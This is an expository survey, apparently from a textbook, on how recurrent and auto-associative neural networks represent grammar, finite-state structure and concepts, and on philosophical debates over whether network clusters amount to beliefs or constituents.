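In his best-known test, Elman replaced "man" throughout a new text with an invented word, "zog", which had a new input code, and ran the trained network on it without further learning. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. The new code probably used one of the two spare input units, which were always off during training. If so, the weights from that unit had never changed, and the pattern for "zog" came almost entirely from the context. This supports Elman's view that context makes up much of a word's representation, but it also shows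 that a word can land in the right class merely because of the words before it.

### One word, many patterns

No two occurrences of a word produced exactly the same hidden pattern. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, and so did those at the end, which split further according to the preceding words. The branch for "girl" was arranged in much the same way.

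Elman took this as a solution to an old problem about types and tokens. A type is a word or kind of thing, such as "boy", and a token is a particular instance of it. Symbolic systems usually keep tokens apart by adding an index, as in John₁ and John₂. In the network, the patterns for all tokens of "boy" lie in one region of the hidden space, which identifies the type, and each token has its own place within that region. A change of context also shifts the patterns for different words in similar ways, so John₁ is to John₂ roughly as Mary₁ is to Mary₂.

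A classical symbol is the same wherever it occurs, whereas the network's pattern for a word varies with context. But distinguishing occurrences of a word in different contexts does not amount to distinguishing individuals. An index can record that the boy in one sentence is the same boy as in another, even if the sentences have nothing else in common. The network's patterns for "boy" differ when the preceding words differ, whether or not the boy is the same. Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about "slower than" also remains open.

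### Agreement across a relative clause

Two- and three-word sentences have too little structure to test the claim that thoughts have constituents. For this reason, Elman (1991) trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences from a small grammar with relative clauses in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*. The grammar had singular and plural nouns and verbs, the names "John" and "Mary", the word "who" and a full stop. The verbs "chase" and "feed" require an object, "see" and "hear" can take one, and "walk" and "live" never do.

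A relative clause can put several words between a subject and its verb. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the verb "feed" has to agree with "boys", although "Mary" is nearer and singular. "Chases" normally needs an object after it, but here its object, "boys", comes earlier. After "boys who Mary chases", the trained network predicted a plural verb rather than another noun. After "boys who Mary", it predicted a verb that requires an object.

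The network learned this only when Elman began with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in stages to 75%. It is doubtful that this order of training helps in general. The handbook chapter *The Simple Recurrent Network* cites a later, extensive series of simulations by Rohde and Plaut, in which starting with simple material usually made the final performance worse.

To see how the network kept track of "boys", Elman used principal component analysis, the first step of Rosenberg's factor analysis of vowels. Principal component analysis can be illustrated with the four invented patterns from the cluster analysis example: P (0.1, 0.1), Q (0.1, 0.3), R (0.9, 0.7) and S (0.9, 0.4).

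1. Subtract the average pattern, (0.5, 0.375), from each point, so that the points are centred on zero.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how far the units vary together. Here the variances are 0.16 and 0.047, and the covariance is 0.07.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue, which is the variance along it. The main direction here is (0.90, 0.43), with a variance of 0.193. The variance along the other is only 0.013.
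4. Multiply each centred point by the main direction and add up the products. This gives −0.48 for P, −0.39 for Q, 0.50 for R and 0.37 for S.

One number now replaces two for each pattern. It keeps over 93% of the variance and still separates P and Q from R and S. The reduction is much greater with 70 hidden units, and a researcher can plot how the pattern moves along one or two directions as the network processes a sentence. A cluster tree shows which states are similar, but not the order in which they occur.

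Elman compared the network's hidden states as it processed "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which was in the training text. Along the second principal component, the states for the two sentences separated at the first noun, stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase", and came together at the main verb, after which it no longer matters whether the subject is singular or plural.

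The hidden units must encode whether the subject is singular or plural, because the first word can affect a prediction four words later only through the context units. The plot suggests that the second component encodes this, but that is less certain, because Elman did not test it directly by shifting the pattern along that component to see whether the predicted verb changed from singular to plural.

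Relative clauses were visible on a plot of components 1 and 11. The path for "boy chases boy" had a characteristic shape. In "boy chases boy who chases boy", the relative clause traced roughly the same shape, shifted to one side, and a further relative clause shifted it again. The position of the copy also depended on which noun the clause described. The eleventh component accounts for much less variance than the first, so variance is a poor guide to what matters for grammar. Elman also had some freedom in choosing what to plot, since 70 components give 2,415 pairs.

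These shifted copies are the closest thing the network has to constituents. The same clause has a similar representation wherever it occurs, and the position of that representation indicates the clause's place in the sentence. But the encoding became unreliable after about three levels of embedding. This caused the most trouble in sentences where one clause interrupts another, because the network has to return to the unfinished clause. Elman did not consider such a limit a defect in itself. People also have trouble with "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away", though they have less trouble when the meaning of a sentence with the same form helps them.

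Elman compared the network to a combination lock. Each number moves the lock into a new state, and whether it opens depends on the whole sequence, but the open lock does not contain the numbers. Words likewise move the network from state to state without being stored in it, so they are not constituents of the final state by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition. Elman argued that the network can respond to grammatical structure anyway.

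### Strings from a finite-state grammar

English has no agreed list of the states a speaker should be in after each word, so it is hard to say whether a network has found the right ones. In 1988, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, used an artificial language that does have such a list, which the psychologist Arthur Reber had devised for experiments on human learning. The language is defined by a finite-state grammar, a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the start to the end spells out a string.

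| Node | Possible letters and the nodes they lead to |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T to 1, P to 2 |
| 1 | S to 1, X to 3 |
| 2 | T to 2, V to 4 |
| 3 | X to 2, S to 5 |
| 4 | P to 3, V to 5 |
| 5 | end of string |

A machine that recognises these strings needs to store only which node it has reached. The latest letter alone does not identify the node, because an X can lead to node 2 or node 3, and different letters can follow each.

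The network had only three hidden units and trained on 60,000 strings, one letter at a time. The researchers counted a letter as predicted if the activity of its output unit was above 0.3. By this criterion, the network accepted every one of 20,000 grammatical strings and made no errors on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical. It also predicted correctly throughout strings of more than 100 letters.

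In a longer account of the same experiment, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, give the activities for the string TXXVV, which follows a start symbol, B. These are the first four steps:

| Symbol read | Node reached | Hidden activities | Main predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.10 | T 0.53, P 0.38 |
| T | 1 | 0.84, 0.00, 0.28 | S 0.39, X 0.56 |
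| X | 3 | 0.74, 0.00, 0.93 | S 0.44, X 0.37 |
| X | 2 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.99 | T 0.50, V 0.55 |

The next V leads to node 4, where P or V may follow, and the final V leads to node 5 and the end of the string.

The two X's have identical input codes but very different hidden patterns, 0.69 apart, because the context units held different activities when they arrived. The patterns for nodes 1 and 3 are 0.66 apart, although both lead to the same predictions, S or X. The network has to keep them separate because an S at node 1 leads back to node 1, while an S at node 3 ends the string. Two situations count as the same machine state only if they require the same outputs whatever comes next.

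Servan-Schreiber and his colleagues clustered the hidden patterns from many strings and found that they grouped by node, whichever letter had led there. Each group also had subgroups that depended on the path to the node. At node 5, for example, patterns after VV were separate from those after PS. A finite-state machine would be in the same state in both cases.

These small differences can affect predictions. The researchers trained another network, with 15 hidden units, on strings of at most eight letters. Either P or V may follow TSSXXV. Only V can follow TSSSXXV, which is one letter longer, because a P would make the string too long. Both strings lead to node 4 of the grammar, but the network's activity for P was 0.54 after the first string and 0.02 after the second.

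In the longer paper, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues say that the neat match between clusters and nodes is the exception. With only three hidden units, the network could represent little besides the current node. Larger networks often had several different patterns for one node, yet recognised the strings just as well. The researchers proposed the name "graded state machine" for a network whose states can be partly alike.

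A finite-state description is still possible, because a machine with more states could also keep count of the letters up to eight. The difference between 0.54 and 0.02 shows only that the six-node diagram is too small. But no finite-state diagram includes the similarity between states. Two states in a finite-state machine are either the same or different, whereas two of the network's patterns for node 4 can be close together and share most of their effects.

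### From clusters to a diagram

Other researchers reversed the procedure by training a network and then trying to work out its diagram from the hidden units alone. A common method divides the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which cuts the hidden space into boxes. The program starts with the box that contains the network's initial pattern, presents each possible letter, and records which box the new pattern falls into. It repeats this from every new box until it finds no more. Each box becomes a state and each observed move becomes an arrow. Finally, a standard algorithm merges states that give the same outputs for all further inputs.

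For the network above, it is enough to label each unit "low" below 0.5 and "high" above it. The four patterns in the table become low-low-low, high-low-low, high-low-high and low-low-high. Every node gets its own box, and the arrows between the boxes match the grammar.

However, the result depends on the cuts. If the cut for the third unit is at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the patterns for nodes 1 and 3 both become high-low-high, so the two nodes share a box. From that box, an X sometimes leads back to the same box and sometimes to the box for node 2. The diagram now seems to show a machine that moves at random, although the network hasn't changed. A careful researcher would notice the ambiguity and cut more finely, but it is harder to know when to stop cutting.

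One can test a finished diagram by comparing its outputs with the network's on new strings. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used a method that merges states instead of starting from boxes, and report diagrams faithful to their networks for every language in a standard set. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, extracted state machines from a network that predicted language.

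A diagram can also be more reliable than the network it came from. Networks often fail on strings much longer than those they trained on, but Tiňo, Horne and colleagues note in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that one can sometimes still extract the correct diagram from such a network. This helps someone who wants to know the grammar, but it makes the diagram an idealised description of the network, because the diagram gives right answers where the network gives wrong ones.

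### Clusters before training

Learning may explain less of the clustering than it seems to. When Servan-Schreiber and his colleagues clustered the patterns of an untrained network reading strings from a simplified grammar, the patterns already grouped by the latest letter, with subgroups for the preceding path. Kolen (1994) argued in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* that this follows from the mathematics of such networks.

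Suppose a network has one hidden unit. At each step, the unit adds a number for the current letter to its old activity and divides the sum by ten. With T = 1, S = 2 and X = 3, and an initial activity of 0, the string TSX gives 0.1, then 0.21, then 0.321. The first decimal place is the number for the latest letter, and the second is the number for the letter before it. All strings ending in SX give values between 0.32 and 0.33, so they form a cluster, even though the unit has learned nothing. They cluster because each step shrinks the differences left by earlier letters, while the current letter adds a new one.

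Kolen built a network with two hidden units and random weights and gave it every string of up to eight letters from Reber's grammar. The hidden patterns clustered by the last two letters of the string. Those letters always determine the node in this grammar, so a suitable output layer could identify the node from the untrained hidden units. He concluded that the most cited "discovery" about training recurrent networks was a property independent of training.

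That goes further than Kolen's result. In the random network, patterns grouped first by the latest letter, so strings ending in TS and XS lay together, although TS leads to node 1 and XS to node 5. The trained network with three hidden units grouped XS with VV, which also leads to node 5, and separated it from TS. Training had rearranged the patterns according to which letters could come next. Kolen's comparison still explains the subgroups for different paths, and it shows that tight clusters alone are not evidence of learning. It also confirms that Elman's 27,000 individual patterns would be likely to group by word even without training.

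### The observer's part in the machine

A more general objection is that the machine may come from how the observer divides the network's continuous states. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, illustrated this with a white dot on a turning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "r" if the dot is in the right half and "l" if it is in the left half. If the wheel turns once every ten looks, the record alternates between five r's and five l's. If it turns once every 20 looks, the record alternates between ten of each.

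Across wheels of all speeds, the records consist of runs of r's followed by equally long runs of l's, give or take one. No finite-state machine can check this rule for runs of every length, because it would need a new state for each possible count. Checking it requires a more powerful machine with a stack, which stores items and removes them in reverse order. If the observer divides the wheel into three regions instead of two, the records contain matching runs of three letters, which a machine with only one stack cannot check. The wheel itself has no stack, and Kolen and Pollack concluded that the computational complexity of a physical system depends both on the system and on how someone measures it.

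The example shows that a complex description does not imply a complex mechanism, but it is weaker as an objection to the work on networks. The description is complex partly because it pools the records of many wheels or, in another version, because the wheel's speed varies chaotically. The wheel also takes no input, while the diagram of a network has to match what the network does after every possible letter. Most ways of dividing the hidden space will fail that test, as the cut at 0.2 did. The network's output weights also limit the choice, because they determine which differences between hidden patterns affect the predictions. The observer does still decide how to read the output, for example by counting every activity above 0.3 as a prediction.

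Kolen's *Fool's Gold* raised a problem that finer cuts cannot solve. Kolen built a network with three recurrent units that outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise, and started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of one another. After one step all of them gave the same output, but by the seventeenth step some gave A and others B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. However small the boxes are, points in the same box will eventually behave differently, so no box is a true state. A program that extracts a diagram will keep finding moves that look random, even though the network is deterministic.

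Kolen constructed this network himself, and it had learned no task. Its existence proves that some recurrent networks have no accurate finite-state diagram of this kind, but not how many trained networks are like it. Kolen accepted that extraction is useful to an engineer who wants a grammar and will discard the network afterwards, but he objected to treating the diagram as an explanation of how the network works.

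### What reliable recognition requires

The tendency of nearby points to separate makes a network less reliable. In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, Casey (1996) proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden space to mimic the states of the smallest deterministic machine that can do the same computation. The proof assumes small disturbances in the hidden activities, such as rounding errors, and requires the network to answer correctly despite them.

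A section of an online text on recurrent networks, *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, sets out what this involves. Each machine state j has a region Xⱼ of the hidden space, and no two regions overlap. Let fₖ be the change that the network makes when it reads symbol k. If the machine moves from state j to state i on symbol k, then

fₖ(Xⱼ) ⊆ Xᵢ,

which means that every point in the region for j has to move to somewhere in the region for i. Points may drift apart within a region, but they may never end up in regions for different states.

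If noise can push a hidden pattern to any nearby point, the network must answer correctly from all of those points, so each state takes up a region of the space. The regions of two states that require different answers to some continuation cannot overlap, because the network would have to give both answers from the same pattern. A bounded space has room for only a limited number of these regions, about a thousand with three hidden units and noise of up to 0.05 in either direction on each.

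Casey also concluded that noisy networks of this type can perform only finite-state computations. His original proof was faulty, and he corrected it in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). "Regular" languages are those that finite-state machines can recognise. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe networks that learned to predict languages outside this class. Casey's result is consistent with theirs, but it implies that noise would prevent such a network from predicting correctly at unlimited length. Elman's grammar is also outside this class, because its clauses can interrupt one another without limit, and his network's encoding degraded after about three levels.

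Casey's theorem answers much of the objection about the observer. Once the language and the reading of the output are fixed, the network's responses to all possible continuations determine which hidden patterns are equivalent, so the observer can't choose how to group them. Tiňo and colleagues add that Casey also justified dividing the space into boxes for such networks, since some finite number of boxes is always enough to cover the regions without ambiguity.

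But the theorem applies only to robust networks, and ordinary training does not ensure robustness. Omlin and Giles (1996) attribute trained networks' failure on long strings to unstable hidden states, and prove that one can construct networks without this fault. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (Manolios and Fanelli, 1994) reports that with long enough training, networks "can become true finite state automata". Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) obtained stable states by adding a little noise to the activation function during training. The hidden units then moved to the extremes of their range and formed distinct clusters, and the networks recovered when disturbed.

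A network of this kind has become a discrete machine in a strong sense, because its diagram predicts its answers exactly without reference to weights or activities. Smolensky thought symbolic descriptions of networks would lack this kind of exactness. But a finite-state machine is not yet a classical architecture, because its states have no parts. Node 3 of Reber's grammar does not contain a T or an X, and the machine's moves depend on which state it is in, not on any structure inside that state. Such a machine also does not explain systematicity, since a diagram can have a path for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John".

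## The true-or-false network: do clusters count as beliefs and concepts?

A state of a network can lack parts and still be a belief or a concept, if it stands for something and affects what the network does. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that many trained networks contain nothing that could be a belief. They concluded that if human memory works like such a network, people have no beliefs either. They took no position on whether human memory works this way, and suspected that critics of connectionism such as Fodor and Pylyshyn would welcome the argument as a reason to reject networks.

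### A network that stores 16 propositions

Their Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it by back-propagation on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". Eight input units code the subject and the other eight code the predicate. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

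The codes make this task easier than it looks:

| Attribute | Code | Units on | True of |
|---|---|---|---|
| scales | 00110000 | 2 | fish |
| fins | 00001100 | 2 | fish |
| gills | 00000011 | 2 | fish |
| legs | 00111100 | 4 | dogs, cats |
| paws | 00110011 | 4 | dogs, cats |
| fur | 00001111 | 4 | dogs, cats |
| fleas | 00111111 | 6 | dogs, cats |

A proposition is true when either the subject is fish or the attribute turns on at least four units, but not both. This is another exclusive-or, which two hidden units can compute. The rule also gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". Ramsey and colleagues cite those answers as evidence that the network generalises, but it may have generalised a pattern in the codes rather than anything about animals. A network that had learned the rule would not need to store 16 separate facts, so it is a doubtful model of memory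 for unrelated facts, such as where someone left the car keys.

### The argument against beliefs

People usually explain each other's actions and inferences by citing particular beliefs and desires, which philosophers call folk psychology. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. Clouseau may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We normally assume that one of these three is what actually happened.

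The argument has four steps:

1. Beliefs, as people ordinarily understand them, are separate states with contents. Each can cause a particular action or inference while others stay idle.
2. In a network like A, each weight helps to store many propositions, and many weights contribute to each answer. No separate part stores a single proposition.
3. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition, and not another, helped to produce an answer. Nothing in the network is a belief in the ordinary sense.
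4. If human memory works like this, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

The view that beliefs do not exist is a form of eliminativism. It also requires assuming that folk psychology is wrong enough about beliefs for us to conclude that there are none. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, but not that there are no planets. Chemists, however, decided that phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, had never existed. Ramsey and colleagues admit that choosing between these outcomes is a judgement call, and they think beliefs, like phlogiston, would turn out not to exist.

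To support the claim about networks, Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained Network B on the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". They found that the two networks differed in many weights, and held that no identifiable part of the difference stored the added proposition.

The codes Ramsey and colleagues used suggest that at least one proposition, "Fish have eggs", can be changed without affecting the others. The code for "eggs", 11001000, turns on two input units that are off in all the other propositions. Only eight weights lead from those two units to the hidden units. Someone could change these weights so that "Fish have eggs" produced the same hidden activities as "Fish have legs", which the network rejects. The network would then reject "Fish have eggs" too, and its answers to the other 16 propositions would stay the same. This works only because of an accident in the coding,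 and it would not work for "Dogs have fur", whose input units are all used in other propositions too. But Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden way of storing propositions separately would seriously undermine their argument, and the network has something close to that for "Fish have eggs", the one proposition they added.

### Clusters as a higher level of description

Ramsey and colleagues also argued that the many possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" share nothing that can be stated in terms of units and weights. The philosopher Andy Clark replied that they may still share something at a higher level of description, and that cluster analysis can reveal it. The three NETtalk networks had completely different weights but nearly the same cluster tree. On Clark's view, the clusters are separate, meaningful states, and a description in terms of weights leaves them out, just as a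 description of a computer's circuits leaves out its program.

One difficulty with counting clusters as beliefs is that beliefs last. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years, usually without thinking about it. A hidden activation pattern exists only while the network processes an input, and the network can have only one at a time. Ramsey and colleagues used this point against the suggestion that each pattern is a belief, and it applies equally to clusters, which are groups of such patterns. A network's disposition to produce a pattern does last, but all its dispositions depend on the same weights, so we cannot say that one was causally active while another was not. Clusters are therefore better candidates for concepts, or for momentary judgements, than for stored beliefs.

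Clark's critics can also reply that a cluster may describe a network without causing anything in it. A cluster groups patterns that occur at different times, but each output depends only on the current pattern and the weights. For example, Bullinaria's network pronounced "give" correctly even though the word's pattern lay among those for words with a long "i".

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argues that clusters causally affect a network's output. Patterns that are close together send similar sums to the next layer, so the cluster a pattern falls in makes a difference to the output. Shea compares this with a computer, in which any voltage between 0 and 1.4 volts might count as a 0. He adds that clusters, unlike individual patterns, can explain why networks often classify new inputs correctly, since the patterns for those inputs often fall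 into clusters that formed during training.

The comparison with voltages holds only if differences within a cluster have little effect, and closeness does not guarantee that. If two patterns differ only on one hidden unit, by 0.1, and that unit has a weight of 20 to an output unit, the output unit's summed inputs differ by 2, which is enough to move a logistic output from 0.27 to 0.73. A researcher could test a particular network by replacing every pattern with the average of its cluster. If the outputs stayed the same, there would be as much reason to call the cluster a cause as there is to call a 0 in a computer one.

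Clark also proposed a way to identify beliefs as causes without finding a separate state for each. Under this test, as Stich describes it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls for help would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects that the test fails for Clouseau. If Clouseau relied on his belief about the train, he might still have reached the same conclusion without it by remembering that the hotel was closed. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

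Backup causes are a problem for this kind of test wherever it is used. Networks add another problem, because it is unclear what would count as the same network without one belief. Retraining it without that proposition would change weights throughout, and the result would depend on the starting weights.

A critic can defeat the eliminativist's argument by refuting any one of its parts. Some critics deny that ordinary belief requires separate inner causes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett often seems to hold that anything that behaves in the right way has beliefs, whatever its mechanism. Clark could not rely on that view, because he agreed that it must be possible to say whether a particular belief caused an action. He therefore has to show that clusters are causes or rely on a test like the one Stich criticised.

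Others deny that a mismatch between the network and our ordinary view of beliefs would show that beliefs do not exist. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics does not confirm our ordinary view of tables and chairs, but does not show that there are none. Stich himself came to doubt the inference. He decided that no correct theory of reference settles whether a word like "belief" still refers to something when the theory behind it is badly wrong, and that eliminativism may be neither true nor false.

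### Concepts as positions in activation space

The philosopher Paul Churchland was sympathetic to eliminativism about beliefs and proposed a different account of how the brain represents the world. On his view, a concept is a position or region in activation space, and concepts are similar in meaning if their positions are close together. Fodor and Lepore's *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) discusses his example of a space for faces. Each dimension corresponds to a feature that affects how alike faces look, such as nose width, and each face has a position in the space. Churchland drew three dimensions but thought people probably use at least 20.

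The proposal fits some findings in psychology. For example, people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, as one might expect if the two words have nearby positions.

Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness makes sense only within a single space. One network may have three hidden units and another ten. Even if they have the same number, nothing makes the first unit in one correspond to the first unit in the other. So it is unclear what it would mean for your concept of a dog to be close to mine. Churchland could say that our spaces are the same if their dimensions have the same meanings, but he would then have to explain sameness of meaning, which closeness was supposed to replace.

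### Comparing distances instead of positions

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that one can compare the distances between patterns without matching up the units. They published a fuller version of the work in 2000. The method has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same m inputs and record the hidden patterns, x₁ to xₘ in one network and y₁ to yₘ in the other.
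2. Compute the Euclidean distance between every two patterns within each network, aᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and bᵢⱼ = ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖. This gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances.
3. Compute the correlation between the lists,

r = Σ(aᵢⱼ − ā)(bᵢⱼ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢⱼ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢⱼ − b̄)²],

where ā and b̄ are the average distances and each sum runs over all pairs i < j.

The cluster analysis example used four invented patterns, P, Q, R and S, from a network with two hidden units. A network with only one hidden unit might have activities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 for the same inputs.

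| Pair | Two-unit network | One-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| R, S | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Q, S | 0.81 | 0.6 |
| P, S | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Q, R | 0.89 | 0.7 |
| P, R | 1.00 | 0.8 |

The correlation is 0.99, although one space is a plane and the other a line. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling all the patterns in a network does not change the result.

Laakso and Cottrell applied the method to networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Three of their four codes for the samples used measurements of the light at different wavelengths, written as decimals, as binary digits or as bell-shaped bumps over several units. The fourth was the sample's serial number, with one unit per digit. The samples were listed in order of colour, so the serial number contained some information about the category. In one experiment, every network had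 three hidden units. In another, the networks had between one and ten hidden units, and those with one or two failed to learn.

| Networks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| same code, three hidden units, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| different codes for the light, three hidden units | above 0.8 |
| decimal code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| serial numbers, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
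| decimal code and serial numbers, second experiment | about 0.3 |

The results for different numbers of hidden units are the most convincing. With the decimal code, the networks agreed closely with one another, but distances between their hidden patterns had a correlation of only 0.23 with distances between inputs, so they had not simply copied the arrangement of their inputs. Some of the agreement must come from the task, since every network had to sort the same samples into the same five groups.

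The results for different codes are weaker than they look because some of the codes were already similar before training. The decimal and bell-shaped codes had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Serial numbers were the real test, because their distances were almost unrelated to those of the other codes. Networks with serial numbers agreed somewhat less well with the rest in the first experiment, and in the second the correlation fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason, but they did not test this.

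### Similar distances and shared content

The method gives a numerical comparison of networks with different units, which answers the objection that such networks have no common space. Fodor and Lepore replied that this was the wrong problem. They had asked how people with different beliefs can share a concept, but the measure shows at most how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. Churchland also needed to show that states with similar distances have similar contents, and Fodor and Lepore found no argument for this.

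They were right that the measure does not establish content. Shea retells a story, never published by the researchers involved, about a network trained to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. All the training photographs with tanks had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network learned to detect the light and failed on new photographs. A second network that really does detect tanks could have exactly the same distances between hidden patterns on the training photographs, for a correlation of 1, although one network responds to tanks and the other to morning light. The same doubt applies to Network A, because its hidden units might distinguish parts of fish from parts of dogs and cats, or merely codes with few active units from codes with many.

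More varied inputs would expose the difference between the two tank networks, but the measure also depends on how the researcher pairs the patterns. Laakso and Cottrell paired two patterns if the same colour sample had produced them. Without that information, a network for colours could match a network for animals perfectly if the distances between patterns happened to be the same in both. Churchland acknowledged this in 1998, when he wrote that a point's content depends on both its position relative to other points and its causal relations to the outside world. Fodor and Lepore then asked why the positions are needed. If causal relations to red things are enough to give one representation its content, they argued, causal relations to dogs should be enough for another.

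They also denied that similarity of content could replace sameness of content. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true if Nixon is in a coma. A theory that gave "dead" only a range of similar meanings would be wrong about when the sentence is true.

Shea has an answer to this, but it uses the distances only to find the clusters, a smaller role than Churchland gave them. A cluster's content is the property that its samples share, that distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters, and that matters for the task. Two networks can then have clusters with exactly the same content even if they are arranged differently. A high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure is good evidence of shared content if the networks have clusters and give the same outputs for the same samples, but a low score does not rule out shared content. Shea takes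 the meanings of the outputs for granted, since the researcher who trains the network supplies them.

Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, Fodor and Lepore require concepts to be constituents that keep the same meaning in different thoughts. Shea's clusters do not meet this requirement. A cluster in a colour network stands for a whole claim, such as "this sample is red", and Shea accepts that the cluster has no separate parts for the sample and the colour.

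## Compressed sentence trees: structure without stored parts

The clusters in a colour network and the nodes of a finite-state machine have no parts, so neither has the constituents that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. In *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* (1989), the computer scientist Pollack described a network he called a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), which learns to pack a whole tree of words into one activation pattern and unpack it again.

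### Packing and unpacking a sentence

A RAAM is an auto-associative network, which means it learns to reproduce its input as its output. It does this through a narrow hidden layer. If each word is a pattern over 10 units, the network has 20 input units, 10 hidden units and 20 output units. The input units hold two patterns side by side. The hidden pattern is as wide as a single word's pattern, so it can go back into the input as if it were a word.

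The sentence "John loves Mary" forms the tree (John (loves Mary)). Encoding and decoding take two steps each:

1. The program puts the patterns for "loves" and "Mary" on the input units. The hidden units produce a pattern of ten numbers, R₁, which stands for "loves Mary".
2. The program puts the pattern for "John" and R₁ on the input units. The hidden units produce R₂, which stands for the whole sentence.
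3. To decode the sentence, the program puts R₂ on the hidden units. The output units produce approximate copies of "John" and R₁.
4. The program recognises the copy of "John" as a word and leaves it alone. It puts the copy of R₁ on the hidden units, and the output units produce approximate copies of "loves" and "Mary".

"Mary loves John" goes through the same weights but gives a different R₂, because the two names enter at different steps and through different input units. A longer sentence takes more steps but uses the same number of units.

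Back-propagation trains the network on each packing step separately, with the input as the target. R₁ is part of the target in the second step, so that target changes whenever the weights change. Training covers only one level of unpacking at a time, so decoding a deep tree works only if each reconstructed pattern is close enough to the original for the next step to succeed. The network does not learn to store the intermediate patterns, feed them back in the right order or decide which outputs are words, so a RAAM also depends on an ordinary program to do these things.

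Pollack first trained a RAAM with ten hidden units on trees of word categories, such as a determiner followed by a noun. One hidden unit separated sentences from other phrases, and another seemed to pick out adjective phrases, although nobody had labelled the phrases. But the network could represent only 32 trees outside its training set, while a grammar allows infinitely many.

A larger RAAM, with 16 hidden units and three branches at each node, learned to encode sentences, including all 16 of the form "X loved Y" that can be made from John, Mary, Pat and "man". Pollack then trained a separate network to turn the pattern for "X loved Y" directly into the pattern for "Y loved X". After learning 12 of the 16 cases, it also got the other four right.

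### What the packed patterns look like

Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1991), in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*, built a RAAM small enough to read directly. It used only two hidden units to encode the eight possible three-letter strings of As and Bs. Their version adds one letter at a time to the pattern for the string so far, and decoding returns the letters in reverse order.

With two hidden units, every packed string is a point on a plane. The output unit for letters indicates A if its activity is below 0.5 and B if it is above. A logistic unit is at exactly 0.5 when its summed input, including its bias, is zero, which in this network happens along the line

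h₂ = 1.78h₁ − 0.801,

where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden activities. Points to the right of the line decode to B and points to the left decode to A, so the side of the line gives the last letter of the string. The middle letter was B if h₂ was above 0.30 for the whole string, and A if it was below. The second hidden unit therefore helps to encode two letters at once. Two units were not quite enough, however: BBB and BAB both came back with A as their first letter.

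Blank and colleagues then trained a RAAM with 30 hidden units on sentences such as "rhino eat meat", from a grammar modelled on Elman's. The grammar had 26 words and allowed 341 sentences. After training on 100 of them, the network encoded and decoded all 100 perfectly, and 80 of another 100. In 15 of the 20 failures, the network activated the right words, but at least one too weakly to count. In the other five, it returned a wrong word, usually of the right grammatical category, such as "jane" for "jeep".

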